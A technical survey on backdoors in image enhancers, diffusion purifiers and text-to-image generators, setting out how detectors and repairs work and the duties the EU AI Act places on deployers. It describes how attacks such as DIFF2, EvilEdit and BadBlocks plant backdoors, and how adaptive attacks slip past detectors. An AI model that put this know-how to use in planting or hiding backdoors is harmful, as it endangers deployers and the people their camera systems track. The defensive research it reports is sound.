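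The deployer can check a super-resolution model's output by shrinking the enhanced picture and subtracting the input, as in the check on training targets described earlier. The difference should be large if the model outputs strong noise or an unrelated picture. It would probably be small for the subtle changes that Guo and colleagues planted, and noise that averages to zero within each block of pixels would produce no difference.

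Other enhancers need different comparisons. The deployer can convert a colourised picture back to grey and compare it with the original. A model that brightens dark pictures changes nearly every pixel by design, so comparing the positions of edges would make more sense.

For super-resolution, the deployer can also correct the output with a standard technique called back-projection:

y′ = y + U(x − D(y))

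Here x is the input, y is the enhanced picture, D averages each 4×4 block, and U copies each pixel into a 4×4 block. Shrinking the corrected picture y′ gives exactly x, apart from errors where a pixel would go below 0 or above 255. A backdoored enhancer could no longer replace a street with an unrelated scene, because the large shapes would have to come from the input. But the correction would leave about 97% of the strength of random noise that varies from pixel to pixel, which might still be enough to confuse a detector.

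If two enhancers come from unrelated suppliers, a trigger for one should have little effect on the other. Buying two different architectures isn't enough, because models trained on the same pictures could fail in the same way. Guo and colleagues' poisoned training set planted a working backdoor in all five architectures they tried. The deployer therefore has to ask each supplier which data it used.

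Even enhancers without backdoors add slightly different fine detail, so the deployer should compare downscaled outputs or the detector's results instead of individual pixels. If two enhancers disagree, the deployer can't tell from that alone which is wrong, although the raw image may help. Averaging the outputs is a poor substitute for an alert, because it halves the attacker's error and so raises the PSNR by only 6 dB.

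Cropping helps only if it removes the trigger. Datta and Shadbolt put their trigger in an area at the top left that probably covered 40% of the image's height and 40% of its width. Even a deployer who knew this would have to cut 40% off the top or the left of every picture to be sure of removing it. Small shifts remove less of the picture but are easier to defeat, since an attacker can train the enhancer on shifted and altered copies of the trigger, as Datta and Shadbolt point out.

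Dividing the image into tiles and enhancing each one separately would keep the whole scene. With a 4×4 grid, that trigger would reach only four of the 16 tiles and could not affect the other 12. However, if an attacker wore the trigger on their clothes, it would still be in the tile that shows them. Tiles also have to overlap to avoid visible seams, which adds work. For example, a 16-pixel margin around each 128-pixel tile adds about 56%.

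Fine-tuning failed to repair a backdoored denoiser in the only test on one. Pruning removes parts of a network that stay inactive on clean pictures, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Guo and colleagues list pruning among the defences designed mostly for classifiers.

It may be easier to train a small enhancer from scratch. The deployer can use its own photographs as targets and shrink them to make the inputs, so it needs no outside data. Datta and Shadbolt trained EDSR on 800 pictures using consumer RTX 2080 graphics cards. Retraining from scratch removes any backdoor in the old weights, but the deployer still has to check the architecture.

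### Purifiers and how attackers can backdoor them

A purifier is a trained model that cleans pictures before another model uses them. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models*, describe how a diffusion model can do this. It first adds random noise to the picture:

x_t = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

Here x contains the pixel values on a scale from −1 to 1, ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and ᾱ starts near 1 and falls with each step. The model then removes the noise step by step. It has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it should restore the dog in a photograph but leave out a faint, unusual pattern.

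Purifiers typically stop adding noise within the first 100 of 1,000 steps, because more noise would destroy the image's content. With a common noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.9 after 100 steps and the noise has a standard deviation of about 40 brightness levels. Noise this strong easily covers a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 15 levels, such as the trigger in *I2I Backdoor*. A large white square would probably survive. A deployer could add more noise to remove it, but that would also erase small faces and number plates, and the purifier would have to replace them with made-up ones.

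Researchers developed these purifiers to remove adversarial examples, and Li and colleagues studied them placed in front of classifiers. Li and colleagues therefore give no success rate for removing the trigger of a backdoored enhancer, but they do show what happens when an attacker supplies the purifier.

Their attack, DIFF2, has two stages. The attacker first optimises a single pattern r that makes a substitute classifier choose the wrong class when blended into any picture:

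x_r = (1 − α)x + αr

The number α sets how strongly the pattern shows. The attacker then keeps r fixed and trains the purifier on clean and triggered pictures together, minimising

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² + λ‖ε* − ε_θ(x_{r,t}, t)‖²

ε_θ is the purifier's estimate of the noise at step t, x_{r,t} is the triggered picture after adding the noise ε*, and λ sets the importance of the backdoor. The first term keeps the purifier working normally. The second teaches it to restore triggered pictures with the trigger intact, so the pattern passes through and fools the classifier behind it.

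A purifier with a backdoor can detect a faint pattern under heavy noise because it has been trained to find that pattern, which is the same every time, and can combine evidence from the whole picture. At any one pixel, the noise is nearly three times as strong as a 15-level pattern, but over the 1,024 pixels of a 32×32 picture, the combined signal is about 11 times the standard deviation of the noise. A clean purifier has not been trained to use this signal.

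In tests by Li and colleagues, DIFF2 reduced classification accuracy after purification by more than 80%. The purifier still handled clean pictures and ordinary adversarial examples well, so a buyer who tested it on both would probably accept it. Buyers have a strong reason to download a purifier rather than train one, since training one diffusion model on pictures of bedrooms took more than two weeks on eight data-centre graphics processors.

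Training a clean purifier in-house is still dangerous if the pictures come from outside. Li and colleagues also describe a version in which the victim fine-tunes a clean purifier on data that includes triggered pictures. The triggered pictures need no false label or damaged target, because the purifier learns to reproduce the picture itself, so checking captions or pairs would find nothing wrong.

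Comparing the classifier's predictions before and after purification would probably fail too, because the trigger is already in the raw image and causes the same misclassification both times. It would be better to compare its predictions on the outputs of two purifiers from unrelated sources. If one purifier is backdoored, the clean one should remove the trigger that the other preserves, and the predictions would then differ. Nobody appears to have tested this.

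DIFF2 also weakens a method that is supposed to give guarantees. In randomised smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture, often after a diffusion model has denoised them, and the most common label wins. If the most likely label has probability p_A and the runner-up has p_B, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. DIFF2 reduced the share of pictures that were both correctly classified and certified in this way by more than 40%.

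The guarantee would not cover a visible trigger in any case. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, R is about 0.64 when σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, while turning a 16×16 patch from black to white changes the picture by √(16 × 16 × 3), or about 28.

A diffusion purifier is also slow, because it runs a large model once for each denoising step. If a step took 50 milliseconds, 100 steps would add five seconds to every picture. That delay may be acceptable for a website that checks uploads, but the purifier could not keep up with a camera recording ten frames a second.

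### When to remove a pre-processing model

Each trained model in a pipeline, including a purifier added to protect an enhancer, brings another supplier, training set and set of weights that nobody can fully check. The deployer should therefore find out whether the pipeline needs an enhancer before defending it.

To test whether the enhancer helps, the deployer runs the detector on the same labelled pictures twice, once with the enhancer and once with ordinary resizing, and counts the people found. Suppose the detector finds 912 of 1,000 people with the enhancer and 905 without it, with 20 found only with the enhancer and 13 found only without it. If the enhancer made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. Such an uncertain gain is a poor reason to keep an enhancer that could hide people from the detector.

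The test set should include the conditions that justified buying the enhancer, such as night-time footage and people far from the camera. An average over mostly daytime pictures could hide a benefit. If the enhancer helps only at night, the deployer can switch it off during the day, which also limits when an attacker can use a backdoor in it.

Some deployers keep an enhancer mainly because guards find its images easier to view. They can send the enhanced image to the guard's screen and the raw one to the detector. A backdoor triggered in the enhancer could still spoil what the guard sees, but it would not affect the detector's input.

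## How can a backdoored image generator be detected and repaired?

A service that sells generated pictures can't drop its generator the way a deployer can sometimes drop an enhancer. If the generator came from a public repository, an attacker may have planted a backdoor in its weights. Some detectors examine the model before deployment and try to recover a trigger. Others monitor the model while it processes a prompt and raise an alert if the process looks abnormal. Monitoring can protect a running service, but it can't show before deployment that a model is free of backdoors, because there is nothing abnormal to detect until someone uses the trigger.

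### How a generator turns noise into a picture

At each step t, a diffusion model's neural network estimates the noise in the unfinished picture x_t, which starts as pure noise, and a fixed formula called the sampler removes part of it. The tests described below mostly used 50 steps. The prompt influences each step through cross-attention layers, which Wei and colleagues give as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

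Q comes from the unfinished picture, K and V come from the prompt's embedding, and d is the length of the vectors. For each region of the picture, the softmax function turns the scores into one weight per word, and these weights add up to 1. For "a dog on a bench", the weights for "dog" should be highest where the dog is taking shape. The grid of weights for one word is its attention map.

An attacker can alter the weights so that a trigger takes effect at several points:

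- **The starting noise.** In 2023, Chou, Chen and Ho published BadDiffusion, which trains a model to turn noise containing a small patch into one fixed picture. Their VillanDiffusion, from the same year, extends the attack to more kinds of diffusion model and to triggers in prompts.
- **The text encoder.** BAGM (2023), the attack with the "burger" example, can plant its backdoor here, among other places.
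- **The attention layers.** EvilEdit (2024) edits the matrices that produce K and V, so that the model treats "beautiful dog" as "zebra". The attacker needs no training data.
- **Small add-ons.** Many users download LoRA modules, which are small files of extra weights that teach a generator a new style or subject. MasqLoRA (2026) hides a backdoor in one.

A text encoder can also carry a backdoor in its architecture, which calls for the inspection methods described earlier.

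### Why detectors for classifiers do not carry over

Neural Cleanse, a backdoor detector from 2019, relies on a classifier's fixed list of classes. For each class, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every picture to that class, so a CIFAR-10 classifier needs ten searches. If one class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, that pattern is probably a trigger.

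Defenders can't check every possible target in a generator, because it can produce an enormous number of different pictures and they don't know which one the attacker chose. *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023) also points out that a generator's pictures have no labels, so defenders can't check a recovered trigger as they would for a classifier. With a classifier, they count how many labels the trigger changes and may call the model backdoored if it changes more than 90%.

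### Searching for a trigger in the starting noise

An and colleagues look instead for a property that a noise trigger should have. The trigger shifts the average of the starting noise, and the model has to carry a related shift through every step until the target picture appears. Their method searches for a pattern τ that minimises

‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λτ‖

Here M is the network's output at the first denoising step T, ε is fresh random noise, E is the average over many samples, and λ is the expected size of the shift. The network's predictions average about zero on ordinary noise, but when the noise contains the trigger, a backdoored network's average prediction includes a scaled copy of the trigger. The search requires the model's weights but no images.

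The defender then adds τ to many samples of noise, generates a batch of pictures from them, and computes their uniformity score and total variation. The uniformity score is the average distance between pairs of pictures, so it is low when they are nearly identical. The total variation measures how noisy the pictures are. A backdoored model tends to produce near-copies of a clear picture, while a clean model, which was not trained on this kind of noise, produces varied pictures of poor quality.

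The defender can set the dividing line by training a classifier on these two measurements from models with known backdoors. If only clean models are available, the defender can choose a false-positive rate, such as 5%, and set thresholds to match. That rate may be acceptable for someone who checks a few downloaded models a year, but would be far too high for checking every prompt.

An and colleagues tested their detector on 151 clean models and 296 backdoored with BadDiffusion, VillanDiffusion or a third attack, TrojDiff. When trained on other attacks, the detector was 98% to 100% accurate in every group. Labeling every model as backdoored would have been 66% accurate. The models were small by current standards, and most generated CIFAR-10 pictures or faces without a text prompt.

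*TERD* (2024) also recovers a trigger from the noise, in two stages. It first estimates the trigger with a substitute distribution, then refines the estimate by running several denoising steps. According to Wu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *BadBlocks*, it describes the different noise attacks with one formula:

x_t = a(x₀, t)x₀ + b(t)ε + c(t)r

Here x₀ is the picture, ε is the noise, r is the trigger, and a, b and c set how much of each is present at step t.

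The defender can use the recovered trigger to check inputs and models. An input is suspicious if its noise is more probable under the recovered trigger distribution than under the ordinary noise distribution. A model is suspicious if these two distributions differ greatly, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

A simplified calculation shows why the input check can work. Suppose a trigger covers 8×8 pixels in three colours, or 192 values, and raises each by half a standard deviation. No single value would stand out. But if clean and triggered inputs have the same spread and the defender has recovered the shift r exactly, flagging every input x with x · r > ‖r‖²/2 would misclassify only about 0.03% of each.

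Wu and colleagues note that *Elijah* and *TERD* mainly address triggers in the noise. Searching the noise would not find a trigger in the prompt, such as a Cyrillic "o". Most text-to-image services also generate the starting noise themselves, so an outside attacker often could not insert a noise trigger. The uniformity score assumes that the attacker wants one fixed picture, so a backdoor that drew a different zebra each time would be harder to recognise.

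### Attention maps and neuron activations

T2IShield, published in 2024, looks for triggers in prompts. In an ordinary picture, each word has its own attention map. Some triggers pull the whole picture towards the attacker's target, and the maps of the other words then start to resemble each other. Researchers call this assimilation. One version of T2IShield averages each word's map over the whole generation process and calculates

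F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of pieces in the prompt, Mᵢ is the map for piece i, and M̄ is the average map. The detector flags a prompt when F is low, because a low value means the maps have become very similar. The defender needs access to the attention layers.

The method has little signal to detect if the trigger changes only part of the picture. BadT2I, an attack from 2023, adds a small patch, while the rest of the picture still follows the prompt. In *Backdoor Sentinel*'s tests, the two versions of T2IShield were right 64% and 72% of the time on a VillanDiffusion backdoor that replaced the entire picture, but did no better than guessing on BadT2I.

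NaviT2I (2025) masks the words of a prompt one at a time and compares the network's neuron activity at the first denoising step. If masking a word changes the activity unusually strongly, that word may be a trigger. The method is fast because it examines only the first step, but it can miss backdoors that act later. Its accuracy was 52.7% on one such attack, which personalised a model to turn a dog into a toy.

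Both methods need access to the inside of the model. A customer of a hosted service could instead use UFID (2025), which needs only the finished pictures. It makes small changes to the prompt, generates about four pictures and checks whether they are suspiciously alike. Each request therefore takes several times as much computation, and the method is less accurate when the backdoor changes only part of the picture. In the same tests, its accuracy was 91.9% on the VillanDiffusion backdoor but 50.9% and 58.9% on two versions of BadT2I.

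### Following the predicted noise over time

*Backdoor Sentinel* (February 2026) uses the network's noise predictions, which every generation run produces anyway. In normal use, predictions at neighbouring steps are similar. When a trigger steers the picture towards the attacker's target, the prediction can change abruptly. The detector measures the change as

TNC_t = MSE(ε̂_t, ε̂_{t−1})

where ε̂_t is the predicted noise at step t and MSE is the mean squared error between the two predictions.

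The defender first runs 500 clean prompts and records the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of this value at each step. The detector then flags a prompt if, at any step it checks, the change exceeds

μ_t + k_t σ_t

The multiplier k_t ranges from 2.5 at the steps where clean values vary most to 6 where they vary least. A single threshold would work less well because the detector checks about 30 steps for each prompt. If the values were normally distributed and independent across steps, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag 0.135% of clean prompts at each step, but about 4% over the whole run.

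The table shows the detector's accuracy in percent on four attacks. Half of the prompts in each test contained a trigger, so guessing would score 50%.

| Generator | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, whole sentence | EvilEdit, dog to zebra | Personalised model, dog to toy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93.8 | 91.2 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 75.0 | 72.9 |
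| SDXL | 92.2 | 87.5 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 76.7 | 85.4 | – | – |

Detection was weakest when the attacker replaced one object with another. The EvilEdit test may also have been too easy, because none of its clean prompts mentioned dogs. It doesn't show whether the detector would wrongly flag a request for an ordinary brown dog.

Users can unintentionally make the detector less accurate by changing the guidance setting found in many generators. This setting controls how strictly the picture follows the prompt, and it also changes the size of the predicted noise. Detection became much worse when the clean baseline came from a guidance value of 7.5 and users chose another value. It recovered when the baseline used the matching value, so a service that lets users change this setting needs a separate baseline for each value.

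The method doesn't need the weights, but a customer can use it only if the provider shares its noise logs. Providers may refuse, because the logs could help someone copy the model. *Backdoor Sentinel* suggests running the detector in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that would release only the result. The researchers did not build or test this setup.

### Learning what normal generation looks like

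The detectors above each look for a particular kind of abnormality. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, instead train a small network to predict how a clean run will continue. Their method, published in September, works in four steps:

1. Run clean prompts through the generator and record the attention weights, the unfinished picture and the predicted noise at every step.
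2. Condense each step into a short list of numbers r_t, such as how widely the attention is spread and how much the picture has changed.
3. Train the small network to predict r_{t+1} from r_t and the step number.
4. For a new prompt, measure the prediction error over short groups of steps and flag the prompt if the worst group exceeds a threshold set on clean prompts.

The defender needs full access to the generator but does not need examples of backdoors or a second, clean generator. However, the clean prompts must not contain the trigger, as with the runtime monitor for architectural backdoors. This is hard to ensure if the trigger is an ordinary word, such as "burger" in BAGM.

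Li and colleagues tested the method on five attacks, including BadT2I, EvilEdit and MasqLoRA, with 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts for each. Accuracy was 96.8% to 99.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 97.2% to 98.7% on SDXL. On BadT2I, accuracy was 99.0% with all three signals combined, but 63.5% with attention alone, 59.5% with the unfinished picture alone and 58.7% with the predicted noise alone.

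The method can also locate the trigger. It replaces each word in a flagged prompt with words that carry little meaning, such as "the" and "with", and checks whether the prediction error falls. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it identified every part of the trigger in 98.8% of prompts with a one-piece trigger and 89.2% of those with a whole-sentence trigger. A deployer could then block the trigger while deciding whether to repair or replace the model.

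### Why the published accuracies disagree

The two 2026 studies tested some of the same detectors on the same kinds of attack and got very different results. The table gives the detectors' accuracy in percent, measured on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Backdoor Sentinel* and on version 1.5 in the study by Li and colleagues. Where there are two figures, they cover different triggers or versions of the detector.

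| Detector | BadT2I, *Backdoor Sentinel* | BadT2I, Li and colleagues | EvilEdit, *Backdoor Sentinel* | EvilEdit, Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | 50.9–58.9 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 62.5 |
| T2IShield | 49.6–51.6 | 84.8 | 49.1–51.0 | 85.3 |
| NaviT2I | 74.5–91.4 | 96.3 | 63.4 | 94.8 |
| Noise consistency (*Backdoor Sentinel*) | 91.2–93.8 | – | 74.4 | – |
| Learned dynamics (Li and colleagues) | – | 99.0 | – | 98.5 |

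The different versions of Stable Diffusion do not explain the gap, because *Backdoor Sentinel* also tested NaviT2I against EvilEdit on version 1.5 and found an accuracy of only 66.1%. Badly chosen thresholds do not explain it either, because the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.70 in that test and 0.955 in the one by Li and colleagues. The studies used different prompts and triggers ("beautiful dog" in one and "beautiful cat" in the other), but such a small change should not turn a weak detector into a strong one. Until an independent group runs all the detectors on the same models and prompts, a deployer should not expect to reproduce the higher figures.

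Accuracy also doesn't show the false-positive rate. When half of the test prompts are triggered, the false-positive rate and the share of triggered prompts missed add up to twice the error rate. For Li and colleagues' detector on BadT2I, the sum is 2%. If the false-positive rate were half of that, or 1%, a service would wrongly flag 10,000 of every million clean prompts. For *Backdoor Sentinel*'s detector on EvilEdit, the sum is 51%.

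### Repairing a generator

If the backdoor is in a separate LoRA add-on and the base model is clean, the simplest repair is to stop loading the add-on. This no longer works once someone has merged the add-on into the model's weights.

For other backdoors, researchers judge a repair by how often the trigger still works and how good the pictures are afterwards. They usually measure quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which passes two sets of pictures through an image classifier and compares the statistics of its internal values:

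FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

The μ terms are the averages for the two sets, the Σ terms describe how the values vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the sets are more alike. FID scores from different studies are not comparable if the reference pictures differ.

Ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures is not enough to remove a backdoor. An and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a BadDiffusion backdoor on 10% of its original training data, and the trigger still worked almost every time. Their repair adds the recovered trigger to noise and trains the model to respond to it the way a frozen copy of the model responds to clean noise. The training also keeps the model's behaviour on clean noise the same.

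After 20 updates, the original trigger no longer worked, but a new search found another pattern that still produced the target picture. An and colleagues therefore added ordinary training on clean pictures. The full repair lowered the attack success rate by an average of 99%, while FID rose by 3% on average and 17% in the worst group. Pictures generated by the backdoored model worked as well as real ones for this training, so a deployer without the original data could use the method. Anyone repairing a model should search for triggers again afterwards, because testing only the known trigger would have missed the second one.

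Other repairs remove or rewrite parts of the network. Diff-Cleanse (2024) reconstructs a trigger and prunes the parts of the network that respond to it. UCE and ReFACT change what a generator associates with a word, UCE by editing the attention layers and ReFACT by editing the text encoder. To use either tool, the deployer has to know which words form the trigger, as with spatial attention unlearning, mentioned earlier.

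*Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair needs only one flagged prompt that contains the trigger. A language model writes 100 longer versions without changing the original words. The compromised generator and a reference generator then draw each one. Fine-tuning minimises

‖ε̂(x_ref) − ε‖² + 0.1 cos(ε̂(x_ref), ε̂(x_poison))

Here x_ref and x_poison are noisy versions of the pictures made by the reference generator and the compromised generator, ε is the noise added to the reference picture, and cos is cosine similarity. The first term trains the compromised generator to restore the normal picture even when the trigger is present. The second makes its noise predictions for the two pictures less alike, which disrupts generation of the attacker's target. The training covers only the part of the generation process where the detector found a problem. It takes 50 updates, or about three minutes on a data-centre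 graphics processor.

The table compares these repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the FID for prompts without a trigger.

| Repair | BadT2I, invisible character | BadT2I, whole sentence | EvilEdit | Personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%; 39.3 | 100%; 41.2 | 46.8%; 36.3 | 92.9%; 54.8 |
| ReFACT | 0.5%; 39.4 | 74.5%; 41.2 | 37.3%; 36.8 | 81.7%; 54.8 |
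| UCE | 0.8%; 128.5 | 0.1%; 46.7 | 0.6%; 112.4 | 91.4%; 73.3 |
| *Backdoor Sentinel* | 0%; 43.5 | 0%; 46.6 | 4%; 44.4 | 2%; 35.1 |

UCE stopped EvilEdit but badly damaged ordinary pictures. It also could not restore the dog, because it had replaced the meaning of "beautiful dog" with an empty prompt. *Backdoor Sentinel*'s repair worked on all four attacks, but image quality worsened on average for three of them, with FID rising by about 15%. The mean FID across all four fell slightly, from 42.9 to 42.4, only because the personalised model used in the fourth attack improved so much.

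In these tests, the reference generator was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model that the attacker had compromised. A deployer who had that copy could switch to it. Repair makes more sense for a company that has fine-tuned the compromised model on private data and wants to keep the result, but the tests did not include such a model. A test on SDXL is more realistic because the reference was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an older and different model. The repair lowered the success rates to 0–5.5% and raised the FID for clean prompts by 0.1–11%.

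The repair also can't start until the detector catches someone using the trigger, and it targets only that trigger. *Awakening the Hydra* describes generators with hundreds of planted concepts, and removing one concept might leave the others in place.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results above are for attacks that weren't designed to avoid detection. An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and designs the backdoor around it. *BadBlocks* describes an attack that alters only about 18 million of Stable Diffusion's 1,066 million parameters, all in one part of the network, and leaves most attention layers unchanged. Wu and colleagues used it to modify RickRolling, an earlier attack on text encoders, and tested five triggers. T2IShield caught 94% to 97% of triggered prompts before the change and 9% to 11% afterwards. The modified attack still worked at least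 97.8% of the time.

T2IShield failed because it averages attention maps over the whole network, so the many normal maps hid the few abnormal ones. A detector that examined each layer separately might do better, but it would make more comparisons and so risk more false alarms. Wu and colleagues say their attack bypasses state-of-the-art defences in general, but they report detection figures only for this version of T2IShield. Ordinary quality checks would not help either, because the backdoor raised FID on Stable Diffusion 1.5 only from 17.98 to 18.78.

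*Elijah* tested an attacker who tried, during training, to make the backdoor resist its repair method. The backdoor never formed, because the two training goals contradicted each other. This is encouraging for defense against noise triggers, but an attacker could avoid the method by putting the trigger in the prompt.

*Backdoor Sentinel* reports two attempts to train a backdoor that its detector would miss. In one, the attacker trained the generator to keep its noise predictions similar from step to step. Enforcing this more strongly made detection worse, but it also made the pictures worse, both with and without the trigger. In the other, the attacker tried to confine a BadT2I backdoor to the last 40% of the generation process, which the detector does not check. The backdoor never worked, probably because a picture's main content is already settled by then. When the attacker used the first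 60% instead, the backdoor always worked and the detector's accuracy was 93% to 94%. The same team designed the detector and the attacks, so an outsider with more time might find a better way around it.

Li and colleagues report no test against an adaptive attacker. They prove that a backdoor's disturbance δ produces a prediction error of at least ‖δ‖ − η, where η is the largest error their network makes on normal runs. A triggered run is therefore certain to have a larger error than any normal run only if the disturbance is more than twice η. A smaller disturbance might escape detection, but it might also be too weak for the backdoor to work. *BadBlocks* would be a useful test, because the detector takes its attention measurements from a single early layer and the attack changes only later parts of the network. Without the attention measurements, the detector's accuracy on BadT2I fell from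 99.0% to 73.6%.

### Tests on newer generators

Most of these defences were developed on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which use a network design called a U-Net. Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use transformers and predict a velocity (the direction in which the unfinished picture should change) instead of the noise. *Backdoor Sentinel*'s detector therefore had to compare successive versions of the unfinished picture on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and the researchers tested only BadT2I there. NaviT2I did no better than guessing on the same model.

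Li and colleagues tested their detector on two transformer-based generators. It was 91.2% accurate on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where they tested only the RickRolling attack, and 92.3% accurate on PixArt-α. NaviT2I scored 83.8% and 85.5%, respectively. Its scores again conflict with its failure in the other study, although the attacks and models differed.

Neither study included FLUX. A deployer of FLUX could plant a harmless backdoor in a private copy and measure how often a detector catches it. The backdoor could, for example, make the model draw a blue square when the prompt contains a made-up word. A detector that missed this backdoor would be unlikely to catch one that an attacker had tried to hide.

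## What do laws and official guidance ask of deployers?

The European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to resist attacks including data poisoning and model poisoning. This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, the organisation that uses the high-risk system, mainly has to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report problems. Both sets of duties start in December 2027. Security agencies have published more specific advice, but it is voluntary.

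### Which image systems are high-risk?

An image system can be high-risk under the Act if it is a regulated product that needs outside assessment, such as a medical device, or if it helps to keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometrics, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Whether an AI system is classified as high-risk usually depends on the purpose its provider intends for it. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation establish that purpose. The Commission would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a high-risk use in the terms of service is not enough if the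 advertising promotes that use.

The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Biometrics* page.

| System | High-risk as biometrics? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies a burglary suspect from a security camera image | Yes | Identifies people without their active involvement |
| Flags "aggressive posture" in police body-camera footage | Yes | Infers an emotion from body and face |
| Recognises banned fans who step up to a stadium gate | No | People take an active part, so the system is not "remote" |
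| Follows a fleeing suspect across cameras by clothing colour and body outline | No | Uses no biometric features |
| Detects whether people are present | No | Does not identify anyone |

The station camera described at the start of this report is therefore high-risk if it compares faces with a database of suspects. It is outside the biometrics category if it only marks the people in each frame or matches them across cameras by their clothes. The attack by Datta and Shadbolt hides a person from a detector, yet the Act may not require a system that only detects people to resist it. Such a system could still be high-risk as a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the law firm Cuatrecasas reads the draft guidelines as limiting that category to systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity.

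Trained pre-processing models are harder to classify. According to another law firm, Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines discourage providers from splitting a system into parts to avoid the rules, but leave some room to exclude "strictly procedural or preparatory functions", particularly when they are supplied separately. Cuatrecasas adds that a system producing a specific recommendation or evaluation cannot count as preparatory. An enhancer produces a picture, so a company selling only the enhancer could argue that its product is preparatory. That argument would not help the provider of a complete identification system, because the provider must make the whole system comply, including the enhancer.

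### What the provider has to do about data and attacks

Article 10 of the Act requires the provider to have suitable practices for collecting training, validation and testing data, recording its origin, labelling it and cleaning it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". Recital 67, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends this to the labels.

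The article discusses bias at length but never mentions poisoning or tampering. A provider that followed it carefully would still have a reason to look for obvious errors, such as a sharp picture paired with a target full of noise. Clean-label poisoning would be easier to miss. The duty to record where data came from would be more useful against it, although the article does not specify how detailed the record must be or require hashes.

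Article 15 deals with attacks directly. A high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", the provider's measures must prevent, detect and respond to:

- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, which manipulates "pre-trained components used in training";
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

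The definition of model poisoning fits a backdoored encoder that a provider downloads and then trains further. It fits less well if the provider places a finished enhancer in front of a detector and trains neither again. The provider would probably still have to deal with a backdoor in the enhancer, since the article also covers model flaws and system vulnerabilities in general. But the article requires measures only "where appropriate", so the provider judges which ones a system needs, at least until a standard or a court settles the question.

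Article 15 mentions technical redundancy, such as backups, as one way to make a system robust, so the station camera's provider could meet part of the duty by running the detector on both the raw and enhanced pictures. The article also requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions, but a deployer can't use that figure to rule out a backdoor.

### What remains for the deployer

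Under Article 26, a deployer of a high-risk system must follow the system's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. If the deployer controls the input data, it must ensure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the system's automatic logs that are under its control for at least six months. The article does not require a deployer to examine the model's weights, graph or training data, or to screen its inputs for triggers.

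Suppose a guard at the station notices that frames turn to noise whenever a certain bag appears. If the operator has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The logs might help investigators find earlier cases, but only if they contain enough information to reconstruct what the camera captured. The guard might not notice, and so not report, an attack that only removed one person from the detector's results.

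Under Article 25, a deployer can also become a provider without meaning to, by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a station operator that bought a people counter and adapted it to identify suspects would take on the provider's duties, including those on training data and poisoning.

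The new provider then needs information that only the original provider has. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, specifies what the original provider must share, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

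Suppliers of parts have a separate duty to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information, technical access and help the provider will get. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) points out that this duty reaches any third party whose model, tool or component ends up in a high-risk system, and that real supply chains are often more complex than the Act's fixed roles. The Omnibus allows fines for companies that ignore either this duty or the one on original providers.

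However, Article 25 exempts people who publish components under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider that downloads a free enhancer from a public repository may therefore have no legal right to be told where the enhancer's training pictures came from. The provider remains responsible for the finished system but has to investigate the enhancer without help.

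### Image generators and training content

An ordinary image generator is often not high-risk, but other parts of the Act can apply to it, and large generators can count as general-purpose AI models. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), since August 2025 providers of such models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The summary may tell a deployer what kinds of source a supplier used, but it does not list files with hashes, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular poisoned picture was in the training set.

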